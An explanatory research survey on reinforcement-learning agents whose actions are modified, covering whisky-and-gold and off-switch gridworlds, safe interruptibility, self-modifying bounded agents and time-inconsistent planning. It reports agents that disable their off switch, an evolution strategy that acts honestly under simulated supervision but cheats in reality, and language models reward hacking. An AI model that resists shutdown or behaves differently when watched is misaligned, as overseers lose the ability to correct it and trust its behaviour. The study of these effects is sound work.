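Leike and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, and asked whether an off-policy algorithm could be made as robust as Sarsa. One approach is to look for the best policy given the agent's own random actions. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) shows that this amounts to solving a modified version of the original problem, and agents trained this way outperformed ones that ignored their own exploration. An agent that solved the corridor this way would value drinking at its true 28.9, provided it modelled the whisky's effect on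 its exploration rate.

### Proposed actions and executed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the on-policy/off-policy distinction doesn't predict which agents drink the whisky. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the action an agent chooses is always the action that happens. The paper's modified-action version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent drunkenness, a damaged motor or a supervisor who overrides the agent. The virtual policy is what the agent proposes, and the empirical policy is what actually happens.

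Learning algorithms try to satisfy different objectives. The three that Langlois and Everitt consider all lead to an optimal policy when actions are not modified, but can lead to different policies when they are.

The simplest objective is reward maximisation, which compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Evolution strategies do this by repeatedly varying a policy and favouring the variants that score best. Their scores reflect every modification, since one that lowers the total reward also lowers the policy's score.

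Q-learning aims at Bellman optimality, which requires each action's value to equal its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. That equation doesn't include the function P, so its solution is the best policy for a world where nothing modifies the agent's actions, even if the agent has only experienced a world where something does.

Sarsa's objective is policy value, so it estimates what the current policy is worth and then improves that policy. This objective can take two forms when something modifies the agent's actions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its target from the policy's proposals and ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, so its estimates account for changes to the agent's later actions. Both algorithms are on-policy, but only empirical Sarsa's objective favors avoiding the whisky.

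In the original environment the two forms hardly differ, because the whisky raises the agent's own exploration rate, so actions drawn from its policy already reflect the whisky's effect. Langlois and Everitt added the randomness after the policy had selected an action. They also shrank the grid to four cells by two. Random moves do less harm in a grid that small, so they made random actions go left or down, away from the gold, 80 percent of the time.

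They tested four algorithms on this world and on another of the 2017 environments, in which an agent can disable its own off switch.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

The main text gives 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million training steps, while the appendix gives 10 runs and 10 million steps. According to the appendix, all runs of a given algorithm ended in the same behaviour.

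Longer training wouldn't stop these agents from drinking the whisky. Leike and colleagues had suggested that problems like this one tend to correct themselves, since a more robust agent earns more reward. But Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified world as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. More experience therefore brings the agent's estimates closer to the values that lead it to drink.

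Empirical Sarsa can allow for an impaired later self, but it ignores changes to the action it is choosing now. Langlois and Everitt show this with a one-step choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favours whichever options the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst option and averaged 0.55.

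### When the same blindness is useful

The table's last column shows why a designer might want an agent to ignore changes to its actions. In the off-switch environment, the agent has to pass through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by detouring to press a button. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nobody stops the agent, and the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. If the supervisor stops it, the agent loses a point per step until the episode ends and finishes with −100. The direct route averages −29, so an agent that predicts its later self correctly will press the button.

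Orseau and Armstrong try to remove this motive in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. With some probability, the agent follows a policy imposed by its operators, and otherwise it follows its own. Whisky is mathematically the same kind of change, since it replaces the agent's choices with random ones most of the time.

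One of their examples shows how accurate foresight creates the motive to avoid interruption. With γ = 0.5, an agent can stay where nobody interrupts it and earn 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total. It can also take a route that pays 1 per step, worth 2, but passes through a place where its operators may force it to take an action that pays nothing. If they force it at least half of the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75. The agent therefore avoids that place if it counts the interruptions, and takes the better-paid route if it ignores them.

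Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by drawing the next action in its target from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced. Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa works the same way, so the repair that makes Sarsa safely interruptible also makes it drink the whisky. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs require interruptions to be random enough for the agent to keep exploring, although the probability of interruption can approach 1 over time.

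MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that don't resist correction. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that helps explain why it works. A system is trying to influence something only if it would change its policy when its actions affected that thing differently. Q-learning settles on the same policy whether or not pressing the button prevents interruptions, and whether or not the whisky makes it drunk, so by this test it isn't trying to influence either.

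Such an agent doesn't protect its off switch either. A Q-learning agent leaves the button alone because the detour would lose it four points, and it would step on the button if it lay on the shortest path. Ignoring interruptions can also be the wrong behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that its operators shut down every night at two. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should predict the shutdown so that it can get its current tasks into a state where the shutdown does little harm.

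Langlois and Everitt give another argument for blindness using a task with a flawed reward. An agent chooses between doing the task in a simulation and doing it for real, and ends up in the other setting 10 percent of the time. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy and, if the policy cheats, aborts the real task with a penalty of 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

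| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the payoffs and the 10 percent chance of landing in the other setting. A fully honest agent that chose the real task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did best because it learned to behave well under observation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low scores, because they cheat openly, which reveals the flaw in the reward.

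### Getting both cases right

An agent can avoid the whisky and also leave the off switch alone if its designers record its actions differently in the two cases. Suppose a drunk agent proposes to step forwards but stumbles backwards. If the record shows the step backwards, Q-learning learns nothing about drunkenness, because stepping backwards had its normal effect. If it instead shows the proposed step forwards, Q-learning learns that stepping forwards often fails after whisky. In the corridor, the agent would then value drinking at 28.9 and abstain.

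The off-switch experiment depended on the same detail. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that, when the supervisor overrode an action, Rainbow recorded the action that was carried out. If it had recorded the proposed action instead, Q-learning would have treated the interruption as a property of that part of the warehouse, giving the agent an incentive to avoid being interrupted.

So designers can record executed actions for interruptions and proposed actions for damage. But they must know in advance which changes are interruptions and which are damage, and they must be able to see both the proposed and the executed action. Langlois and Everitt add that the method works only if the change depends on what the policy proposes in the current state. It would fail for the supervisor in the simulation task, who decides based on how the agent would behave somewhere else.

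Differences in what the agent records might also explain a replication that had the opposite result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanisms*, Francuski trained three algorithms on whisky and gold. DQN, the Q-learning method Rainbow is based on, learned to avoid the whisky, as did another algorithm that learns from stored experience. The on-policy algorithm, A2C, always went straight for the gold. If the environment scrambled the drunk agent's actions and DQN recorded the actions it proposed, DQN would have learned to abstain for the reason just given. But Francuski doesn't describe this part of the code, and other differences could matter, such as an exploration rate that fell to zero during training. The agents could also lose a good policy if training continued, so Francuski recommends monitoring training and stopping it at the right moment.

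### Language models and the same two worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of the gridworlds to study how language models exploit flawed rewards. In one run, a model wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, and it kept doing so.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on whisky and gold. The instructions described the whisky as an item worth 5 points and left out that it randomises later actions. Both models took it and earned about 1 point, and asking them to reason step by step made no difference. In another condition, the models reviewed their rewards after every three attempts and wrote themselves new instructions. Both then walked around the whisky and earned about 44 points.

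The models' first mistake differs from Q-learning's, since nobody had told them what the whisky did and they had no experience of it. Reviewing the rewards helped because a whole episode's total reflects the reward lost by being drunk, as it does for an evolution strategy. The test also makes the whisky unusually harmful, because each model had to write out all its moves in advance and couldn't correct its course after a random step.

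In the off-switch world, Claude pressed the button whether or not it reviewed its rewards. With review, it therefore behaved like empirical Sarsa, which avoids the whisky and disables the switch. Gemini rarely pressed the button under any condition, but it often failed to reach the goal. Gallego then added a one-bit warning after each dangerous action, including pressing the button and drinking the whisky, without explaining the danger. With these warnings, Claude avoided both.

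## Nearly optimal agents whose later versions get worse

A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it makes its estimates as if it will be sober afterwards. An agent that predicts its later self correctly can still end up with a bad later self if it chooses slightly carelessly. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only safe changes to itself, but their proof requires the agent to be perfect. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) works out how much of that safety remains when the agent has small flaws.

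The model is the same, but the agent values changes realistically and has one of four flaws. It may choose actions and successors that are up to ε (epsilon) worse than the best available, counting the whole discounted future. Either its utility function or its predicted probabilities may be off by up to ε at each step. Or its discount factor may be too small, so that it discounts the future too steeply.

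The table applies their bounds to an example of each flaw, with γ = 0.9. The loss at a step is how much more the agent could earn from that step on than it will, discounted to that step rather than to the start.

| Flaw | Size in this example | Worst loss at step 1 | Worst loss at step 67 | Most it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | Total value up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
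| Wrong utility function | Each step's utility off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 10 |
| Too much discounting | 0.9 where 0.99 is correct | 87 | 87 | 100 |

Only the loss from suboptimal choices grows. An agent whose only flaw is a slightly wrong utility function is still perfect by that function's standard, so it installs only successors that are also perfect by that standard, and their choices are no worse than its own. The same holds for an agent whose only flaw is slightly wrong beliefs.

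### How a small loss grows

Suppose that from step t on the agent will lose δ (delta), measured at step t. Discounted back to step 1, that loss is γ^(t−1)·δ. An agent that is within ε of optimal at step 1 can't have a larger total loss than ε, so γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, and therefore

δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)

The agent also can't lose more than the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ). The expected loss at step t is at most the smaller of these two amounts (Theorem 7 in the paper).

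With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. With γ = 0.99, it grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches the maximum of 100 at step 918. Steeper discounting speeds up the decline because it makes later losses count for less at step 1.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this bound. Their example is an agent that earns 1 per step if it works and 0 if it doesn't. At each step, its current policy decides whether to work and installs the next policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first 66 policies work and all later ones do nothing. At step 67 the agent loses the full 10, but discounted to step 1 this loss is less than 0.01, so the first policy counts as nearly optimal.

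A single fixed policy that worked for 66 steps and then stopped would also be nearly optimal at step 1, but testing it from step 60 would reveal the problem. The first policy in the chain passes that test because the agent works for 66 steps whenever that policy takes over. Without self-modification, an agent that passed the test in every situation would stay within ε of optimal forever. Here, the agent uses the tested policy for only one step. Reinstalling that policy at step 67 would recover almost all of the lost 10.

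The bound is an average over what the agent might observe, so an unlucky agent can do much worse much sooner. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, the agent's first observation is a signal that appears with probability 0.001. If the signal appears, the agent's successor never earns anything, so the agent loses all 10 from step 2 on. Otherwise, the successor behaves perfectly. Averaged over both observations and discounted to step 1, the loss is 0.009, so this agent is also within 0.01 of optimal.

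If we care only about the discounted total at step 1, none of this matters, because the agent never loses more than ε of it. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about designers who care about the long run but use discounting only for convenience, for example because planning for the distant future would take too much computation. In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask what could replace it.

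### A planner that stops at its horizon

Designers truncate plans for the same reason, to save computation. Tětek and colleagues don't apply Theorem 7 to truncated planning, so the derivation below and its figures are not theirs.

Suppose an agent's only flaw is that it plans exactly H steps and ignores everything later. Its world model is correct, its valuation is realistic, and it always finds the plan with the highest discounted utility over the H steps, including which successor to install. No policy can do better within those steps. After them, another policy could get at most 1 more utility per step, which adds up to at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ) when discounted to step 1. The agent is therefore within ε = γ^H/(1 − γ) of optimal.

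Substituting this ε into Theorem 7 gives the most the agent can expect to lose from step t on:

γ^H / ((1 − γ)·γ^(t−1)) = γ^(H−t+1) / (1 − γ)

At step H + 1 the exponent is zero and the bound equals 1/(1 − γ), which is everything. The guarantee about the later self therefore covers the same steps as the plan and ends with it. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum of 10, the worst losses are:

| Horizon (H) | Step 1 | Step 11 | Step 21 | Step 67 |
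|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 66 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 10 |

An agent with a 66-step horizon could easily install the chain of policies that stops working at step 67, because over 66 steps the chain earns exactly as much as a policy that works forever. Hibbard's rule that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain would prevent the switch when the two tie. But if the chain earned slightly more at any point in the 66 steps, the agent would prefer it. Cutting off the lookahead at step 66 makes this self-corrupting action look safer than it is, even though the agent predicts its successor correctly at every step it examines.

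This problem doesn't depend on discounting. If an agent runs for T steps, counts them all equally and starts within ε of optimal, its expected later loss also stays within ε, because later losses count in full. But a planner that examines only H of the T steps may be as much as T − H below optimal. From step H + 1 on, at most T − H steps remain, so the planner may lose everything it could still earn. With 20 steps and a horizon of four, it has no guarantee from step 5 on. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying finite, undiscounted tasks to get stronger results, but that change alone would not help a truncated planner.

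The derivation assumes that the agent knows what its successor will do over the next H steps, which is a strong assumption if the successor is also a planner. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) points out that tomorrow's planner will look one day past today's horizon, so predicting its choice requires looking that far today. The same reasoning applies to every later day, which pushes the horizon into the distant future. An agent that replans without looking that far ahead may not carry out even its first H steps as planned.

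As in the 20-step illustration, a tail estimate helps only if it accounts for changes to the agent. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound for an agent that repeatedly plans H steps ahead and uses a learned value for the rest. The learned value contributes a term proportional to γ^H times its largest error in any state. The bound doesn't grow with time because the agent keeps the same planner, and it doesn't cover an agent that replaces its planner.

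### Why impatience is different

An agent that discounts too steeply also neglects the distant future. Its loss doesn't grow over time, but it can be very large from the start. In their proof of Theorem 13, Tětek and colleagues derive the worst case. For an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99, it is a choice between two streams of utility. The first gives 1 at each of the first six steps, 0.18 at the seventh and then nothing. The second gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 both are worth about 4.8, so the agent may choose the first. At 0.99 they are worth about 6 and 93, so that choice loses the agent about 87 out of a possible 100.

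The ability to self-modify doesn't increase this loss. Under exponential discounting, the agent's later selves rank the remaining options the same way it does now, so an agent that optimises perfectly has no reason to install a successor that would choose differently. Tětek and colleagues also measure loss against the best outcome still possible from the agent's current position. Once the agent has taken the quick stream and permanently given up the other, the missed utility no longer counts as a loss at later steps.

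Theorem 13 doesn't cover an agent with a hard planning window. Such an agent's later selves can disagree with its plan, while an impatient agent's later selves can't. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that an agent's plans stay consistent only if the weights it gives to future steps keep the same proportions as time passes. Exponential discounting is the only consistent rule that weights a step purely by how far away it is. With γ = 0.9, each future step's weight grows by a factor of 1/0.9 as it comes one step closer, so the proportions never change. With a four-step window, step 5 has no weight at step 1 but has some at step 2, so the proportions change.

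### How likely the worst case is

Theorem 7 is a worst-case result, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this badly. The agent in their example uses up its permitted error in the most harmful way, though nothing pushes it to stop working. When the utility function is wrong, they show that the average loss from random errors can be a quarter of the loss from the worst ones. They have no such result for suboptimal choices, so their paper doesn't establish how fast a typical careless agent would decline.

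The model also lets the agent replace itself completely at any step. Tětek and colleagues argue that an agent in a complex environment might achieve almost as much over time through limited changes. Their model has no operators who could correct the agent. In their example, an operator who reinstalled the first policy every 30 steps would prevent the loss entirely, provided the agent didn't resist.

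The agents in the model don't reason explicitly about their own error. Tětek and colleagues note that in this model such reasoning would be subject to the same error, so an agent aware of its carelessness might still change itself. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits would be more reluctant to do so. A truncated planner has one advantage, since its designers know exactly which steps it ignores.

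### Checking every successor

The bound in Theorem 7 is already within a factor of γ of the worst case, so it can't be tightened much. There seem to be no direct tests of it. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) review research on AI systems that revise the way they improve themselves. They find that evaluations focus more on capability gains than on whether the systems still obey their constraints and respond to intervention.

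Other recent papers change the conditions that produce the decline. Theorem 7 relies on a single guarantee at step 1, which weakens over time. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a new guarantee for every change. Its agent rewrites its own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. The agent adopts a new version only if, on a sample of user tasks, that version does sufficiently better where the current one fails and changes little where the current one succeeds. Cai, Zhang and colleagues calculate a minimum gain from each test and prove that, with high probability, the last version beats the first by at least the sum of these gains. This method limits performance, because near a perfect score the remaining gains are too small for the test to confirm.

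*SGM* (2025) limits the total risk of accepting changes that aren't improvements. It sets a maximum probability of accepting each proposed change if it isn't an improvement, and these maximums must add up to no more than a fixed total. For example, an agent could allow 2.5 percent for the first change, 1.25 percent for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. The probability that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5 percent, however many changes it considers. An agent that rewrites how it learns also needs a limit on the complexity of all the models its changes could lead to. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that without this limit, standard guarantees about learning from limited data no longer hold after self-modification.

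Testing every successor protects only what the tests measure, and tests, like lookahead, are truncated. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of updates that all pass an exact test with a time limit while the system gets steadily worse. In a version with ten tasks, the original system can solve all ten but takes too long on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the tasks.

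The cutoff here limits computing time per task instead of steps in a plan, but it hides the loss in the same way. It also does more harm than a tie between two plans, because every damaging update looks like a strict improvement, so Hibbard's rule would accept them all. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how fast performance could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

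## The agent with a fixed window that postpones forever

In the cases so far, something changed the agent, such as a rewrite of its policy or a flask of whisky. But a planner with a fixed window can come to disagree with its own plans even if nothing changes it. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of one that could collect a reward at any step but never does.

### Waiting one more step

At each step, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward, after which it earns nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and n/(n + 1) at step n. The agent's horizon is two steps. It gives equal weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and ignores all later rewards.

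At step 1, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 one step later, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. But at step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 one step later, so it waits again.

| Step | Collect now | Wait one step, then collect | Wait two steps, then collect (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |

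The gain from waiting keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Some learned robot controllers fail the same way, putting off their arrival at a goal.

The plan leaves out everything from the third step on, and at every step the agent wrongly assumes that its next self will collect the reward as intended. At step 1 it values waiting at 2/3, when waiting is worth 0. An accurate tail estimate wouldn't correct this, because the false assumption concerns a step inside the window. The agent never collects anything, so the true value of reaching step 3 is zero, and adding it wouldn't change the plan's score.

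A longer window doesn't help either. With H = 10, the agent plans to collect at step 10, and one step later it plans to collect at step 11. The agent earns something only when H = 1, because it then compares getting 1/2 now with getting nothing and takes the 1/2.

Discounting inside the window ends the wait. With γ = 0.9, the agent at step 3 compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and collects. An agent with the same γ and no window would also collect at step 3. With neither discounting nor a window, an agent would have no best plan, because waiting another step always increases the reward.

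### The goals stay and the window moves

Only the position of the agent's window changes between step 1 and step 2. The agent still likes the same rewards, still counts two steps, and has learned nothing. At step 1 it gave the reward at step 3 no weight, but at step 2 it gives that reward as much weight as the one it could collect immediately.

The economist Robert Strotz described the underlying problem half a century earlier in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or care less about it because the day is far off. Only the second kind of weight can change from day to day as the date approaches, because it depends on how far away the date is.

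The earlier result about proportions comes from Lattimore and Hutter's characterisation theorem. The theorem shows that the agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, at each later step, its weights for the remaining steps are the weights it gave those steps at step 1, multiplied by a common factor.

An agent with a fixed end date passes the test. If it counts every step up to step 4 equally, its weights for steps 1 to 5 are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 at step 1. At step 2, its weights for steps 2 to 5 are 1, 1, 1, 0, so the multiplier is 1. The two-step sliding window fails because step 3 has weight 0 at step 1 and weight 1 at step 2, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1.

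Every consistent agent must pass, because if the ratio of its weights on two future steps changed over time, we could offer it a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, sized so that it would prefer one now and the other later.

An agent can become more far-sighted as it gets older and still pass the consistency test, provided its first list of weights already reflects this change.

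*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes time inconsistency as bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. It avoids the problem by giving the agent a fixed lifetime. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, is that someone has to know the lifetime in advance.

### How much a small inconsistency costs

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights nearly pass the test loses little. They measure the mismatch between two lists of weights by summing the absolute differences over the steps still to come. The agent's loss, judged by its weights at step 1, is at most the sum of the mismatches between each list and the next, plus the mismatch between the first list and the list at the step where the first self has nothing left to gain. Rounding errors in a consistent rule therefore do little harm, although in some environments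 the loss comes close to this limit.

For the two-step window in the waiting example, the theorem limits the loss to 4, but the agent can lose at most 2/3, so the limit is uninformative. The theorem is more useful for a planner that discounts exponentially and ignores rewards beyond a cutoff. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a cutoff at 66 steps limits the loss to about 0.02 out of a possible 10. At 20 steps the limit is 2.1 out of 8.8, and at five steps it exceeds the most reward the agent could count.

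Programs that play chess and similar games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a sliding window. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this seems rarely to make such programs behave badly, presumably because most games don't reward waiting as their example does, but they don't test this. A program that scores a win the same at any depth could still put off a checkmate it has found.

### A planner that procrastinated for 200 steps

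Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed a working planner that postponed endlessly. The agent had an exact model of its environment and looked 10 steps ahead using Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures to find a good plan. At any step it could take a reward of 4 or start a six-step route that ended in a reward of 1,000.

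In one run, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. It never set out, and earned 792. An agent that kept following the route to the large reward would have earned 33,000.

Lamont and colleagues attribute this to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd). The weight falls steeply at first and then slowly, so hyperbolic discounting fails the consistency test. They tried 11 values of κ between 1 and 3, and only κ = 1.8 produced the procrastination. Neither exponential discounting nor a consistent rule that made the agent more patient with age produced it.

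However, the printed formula doesn't explain the result. With κ = 1.8, the large reward has a weight of 0.1 if the agent sets out immediately and 0.085 if it waits a step. Setting out immediately is worth about 100, and taking the 4 first about 89. The paper also reports that the agent was far-sighted above 1.8 and short-sighted below, although a larger κ should make it less patient. The program may not have calculated the weights as described. The run still shows a planner indefinitely renewing a good plan without carrying it out, but it is weak evidence about which discount rule causes this.

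An agent with a ten-step window and no discounting could behave the same way in this environment. Setting out immediately and waiting one step both score 1,016 over those ten steps, so whether the agent ever set out would depend on how it broke ties.

### Planning around a later self

Strotz found that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will generally not keep to it, even if everything turns out as expected, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. People who don't recognise that they will change their plans become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do recognise it can precommit by removing later options, as Odysseus did by having himself tied up, or they can choose the best plan among those their later selves will follow.

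The spendthrift is a naive agent, and the planner who allows for later disobedience is a sophisticated one. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) gives the example of a smoker for whom the burden of quitting grows by about 65 percent with each period of delay. The smoker discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so quitting one period from now seems only 1.65/2 = 0.82 times as burdensome as quitting today. A naive smoker always plans to quit one period later and never does. With ten periods to live, the final burden is 148 times that of quitting at the start. A smoker who foresaw this would compare 1 today with 148/11 = 13.5, the discounted burden of never quitting, and quit immediately.

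Lattimore and Hutter formalise this kind of foresight as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the outcome by its own weights. A sophisticated agent follows a policy that no single player would want to depart from, given what the later players will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists whenever rewards in the distant future matter little enough.

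In one of their examples, the first self can collect 4 and stop, or collect 1 and move on. If it moves on, its next self can either take 3 immediately, or take 1 and then 3 a step later. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so stopping is worth 8, moving on and taking 3 is worth 5, and moving on and taking 1 and then 3 is worth 9. But the second self weights step 2 at 3 and step 3 at 1, so it prefers to take 3 immediately. A naive agent moves on expecting 9 but gets 5, while a sophisticated agent stops and gets 8.

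In the waiting example, exactly two policies satisfy every self. Under one, the agent collects only at odd steps, so it takes 1/2 at step 1. Under the other, it collects only at even steps, so it takes 2/3 at step 2. The self at step 2 collects because it expects the self at step 3 to wait, and it gives no weight to step 4. Either policy beats earning nothing. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the better policy because it moves first, but they regard the lack of a unique answer as another reason to use consistent discounting. The agent also has to know exactly how each of its later selves will weigh the future.

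### Tasks as routes through a graph

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a graph to find out how costly naive planning can get. Each point is a stage of progress, each link has a cost, and the agent must reach the goal. The agent sees every route to the goal, so it truncates nothing. But it is present-biased, multiplying the cost of its next step by a number b greater than 1 and counting all later costs at face value. These weights also fail the consistency test, because steps 2 and 3 count equally when the agent is at step 1 but not when it is at step 2.

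Here is one of their examples, rescaled so that b = 2. The second and third routes share their first step, then split at a fork.

| Costs along the route | True total | As seen from the start | As seen from the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 36 | |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 34 | 20 |

The agent sets out on the route that costs 24, changes its mind at the fork, and pays 26. The cheapest route costs 20.

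Much larger losses come from a structure based on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off sending a package for months because each day it seemed better to send it the next day. Suppose waiting costs nothing, but the cost of finishing the task starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.9 with each postponement. With b = 2, finishing now seems to cost 2 and finishing at the next step seems to cost 1.9, so the agent waits. The same comparison holds at every later step. If the agent has to finish after ten postponements, the task costs 613.

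The ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Kleinberg and Oren prove that such growth requires a large version of Akerlof's structure, a long chain of points that each have their own way to the goal. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) find the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If a graph contains no such structure with k points in its chain, the ratio is at most b^(k−2). With b = 2 and k = 5, the agent's cost is at most eight times the lowest possible cost.

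These results assume that the agent's bias never changes. *Inconsistent Planning* (2021) describes later work in which the bias varies randomly from step to step. The worst-case ratio is then exponential or constant, depending on how the bias varies.

Removing options can help a naive agent. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has three weeks to finish two projects and leaves both until the last week, when the work seems like too much effort and the student drops the course. If one project is due at the end of the second week, the student completes the course. Tang and colleagues prove that finding suitable options to remove is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every graph.

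### When foresight makes things worse

Foresight strongly protects an agent that is minimizing cost. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph. In the task where the naive agent incurs a cost of 613, a sophisticated agent with the same bias incurs at most 2.

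A sophisticated agent can still incur a higher total cost than a naive one. Suppose b = 2, so an agent counts immediate costs double. One route costs nothing now and 21.8 later. The other costs 10 now, after which the agent can finish immediately for 1 or postpone at a cost of 1.9. A naive agent expects to finish for 1, so it estimates the second route's cost at 21 and takes it. It then postpones, because finishing immediately now counts as 2, and its total cost is 11.9. A sophisticated agent predicts the postponement, estimates the second route's cost at 21.9, and takes the first route for 21.8.

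With rewards, the worst cases are reversed. Suppose an agent with b = 2 can collect 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 or 13.03 at five successive steps, but only once. At step 4, collecting 6.86 immediately seems worth 13.72, so both kinds of agent would take it. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it waits for the 13.03 until step 4 and then takes 6.86. A sophisticated agent knows at step 3 that waiting would get it only 6.86. Collecting 3.61 immediately seems worth 7.22, so it would collect then. The same reasoning applies at steps 2 and 1, so it collects 1 at the start.

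O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call this unwinding. Naivety helps here because the agent overestimates what it will gain by waiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. If the sophisticated agent could precommit by removing just the option of taking 6.86, every earlier self would wait and the agent would collect 13.03.

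The naive agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example also seeks rewards, yet it gets nothing. The guarantee doesn't apply because that agent ignores everything beyond its window and the game never ends. If the game ended at step 20, the naive agent would wait until then and collect 20/21, the highest reward available. A sophisticated agent with the same two-step window would reason backwards from step 20 and stop too early, collecting 2/3 at step 2, although the same foresight keeps it from waiting forever in the endless game.

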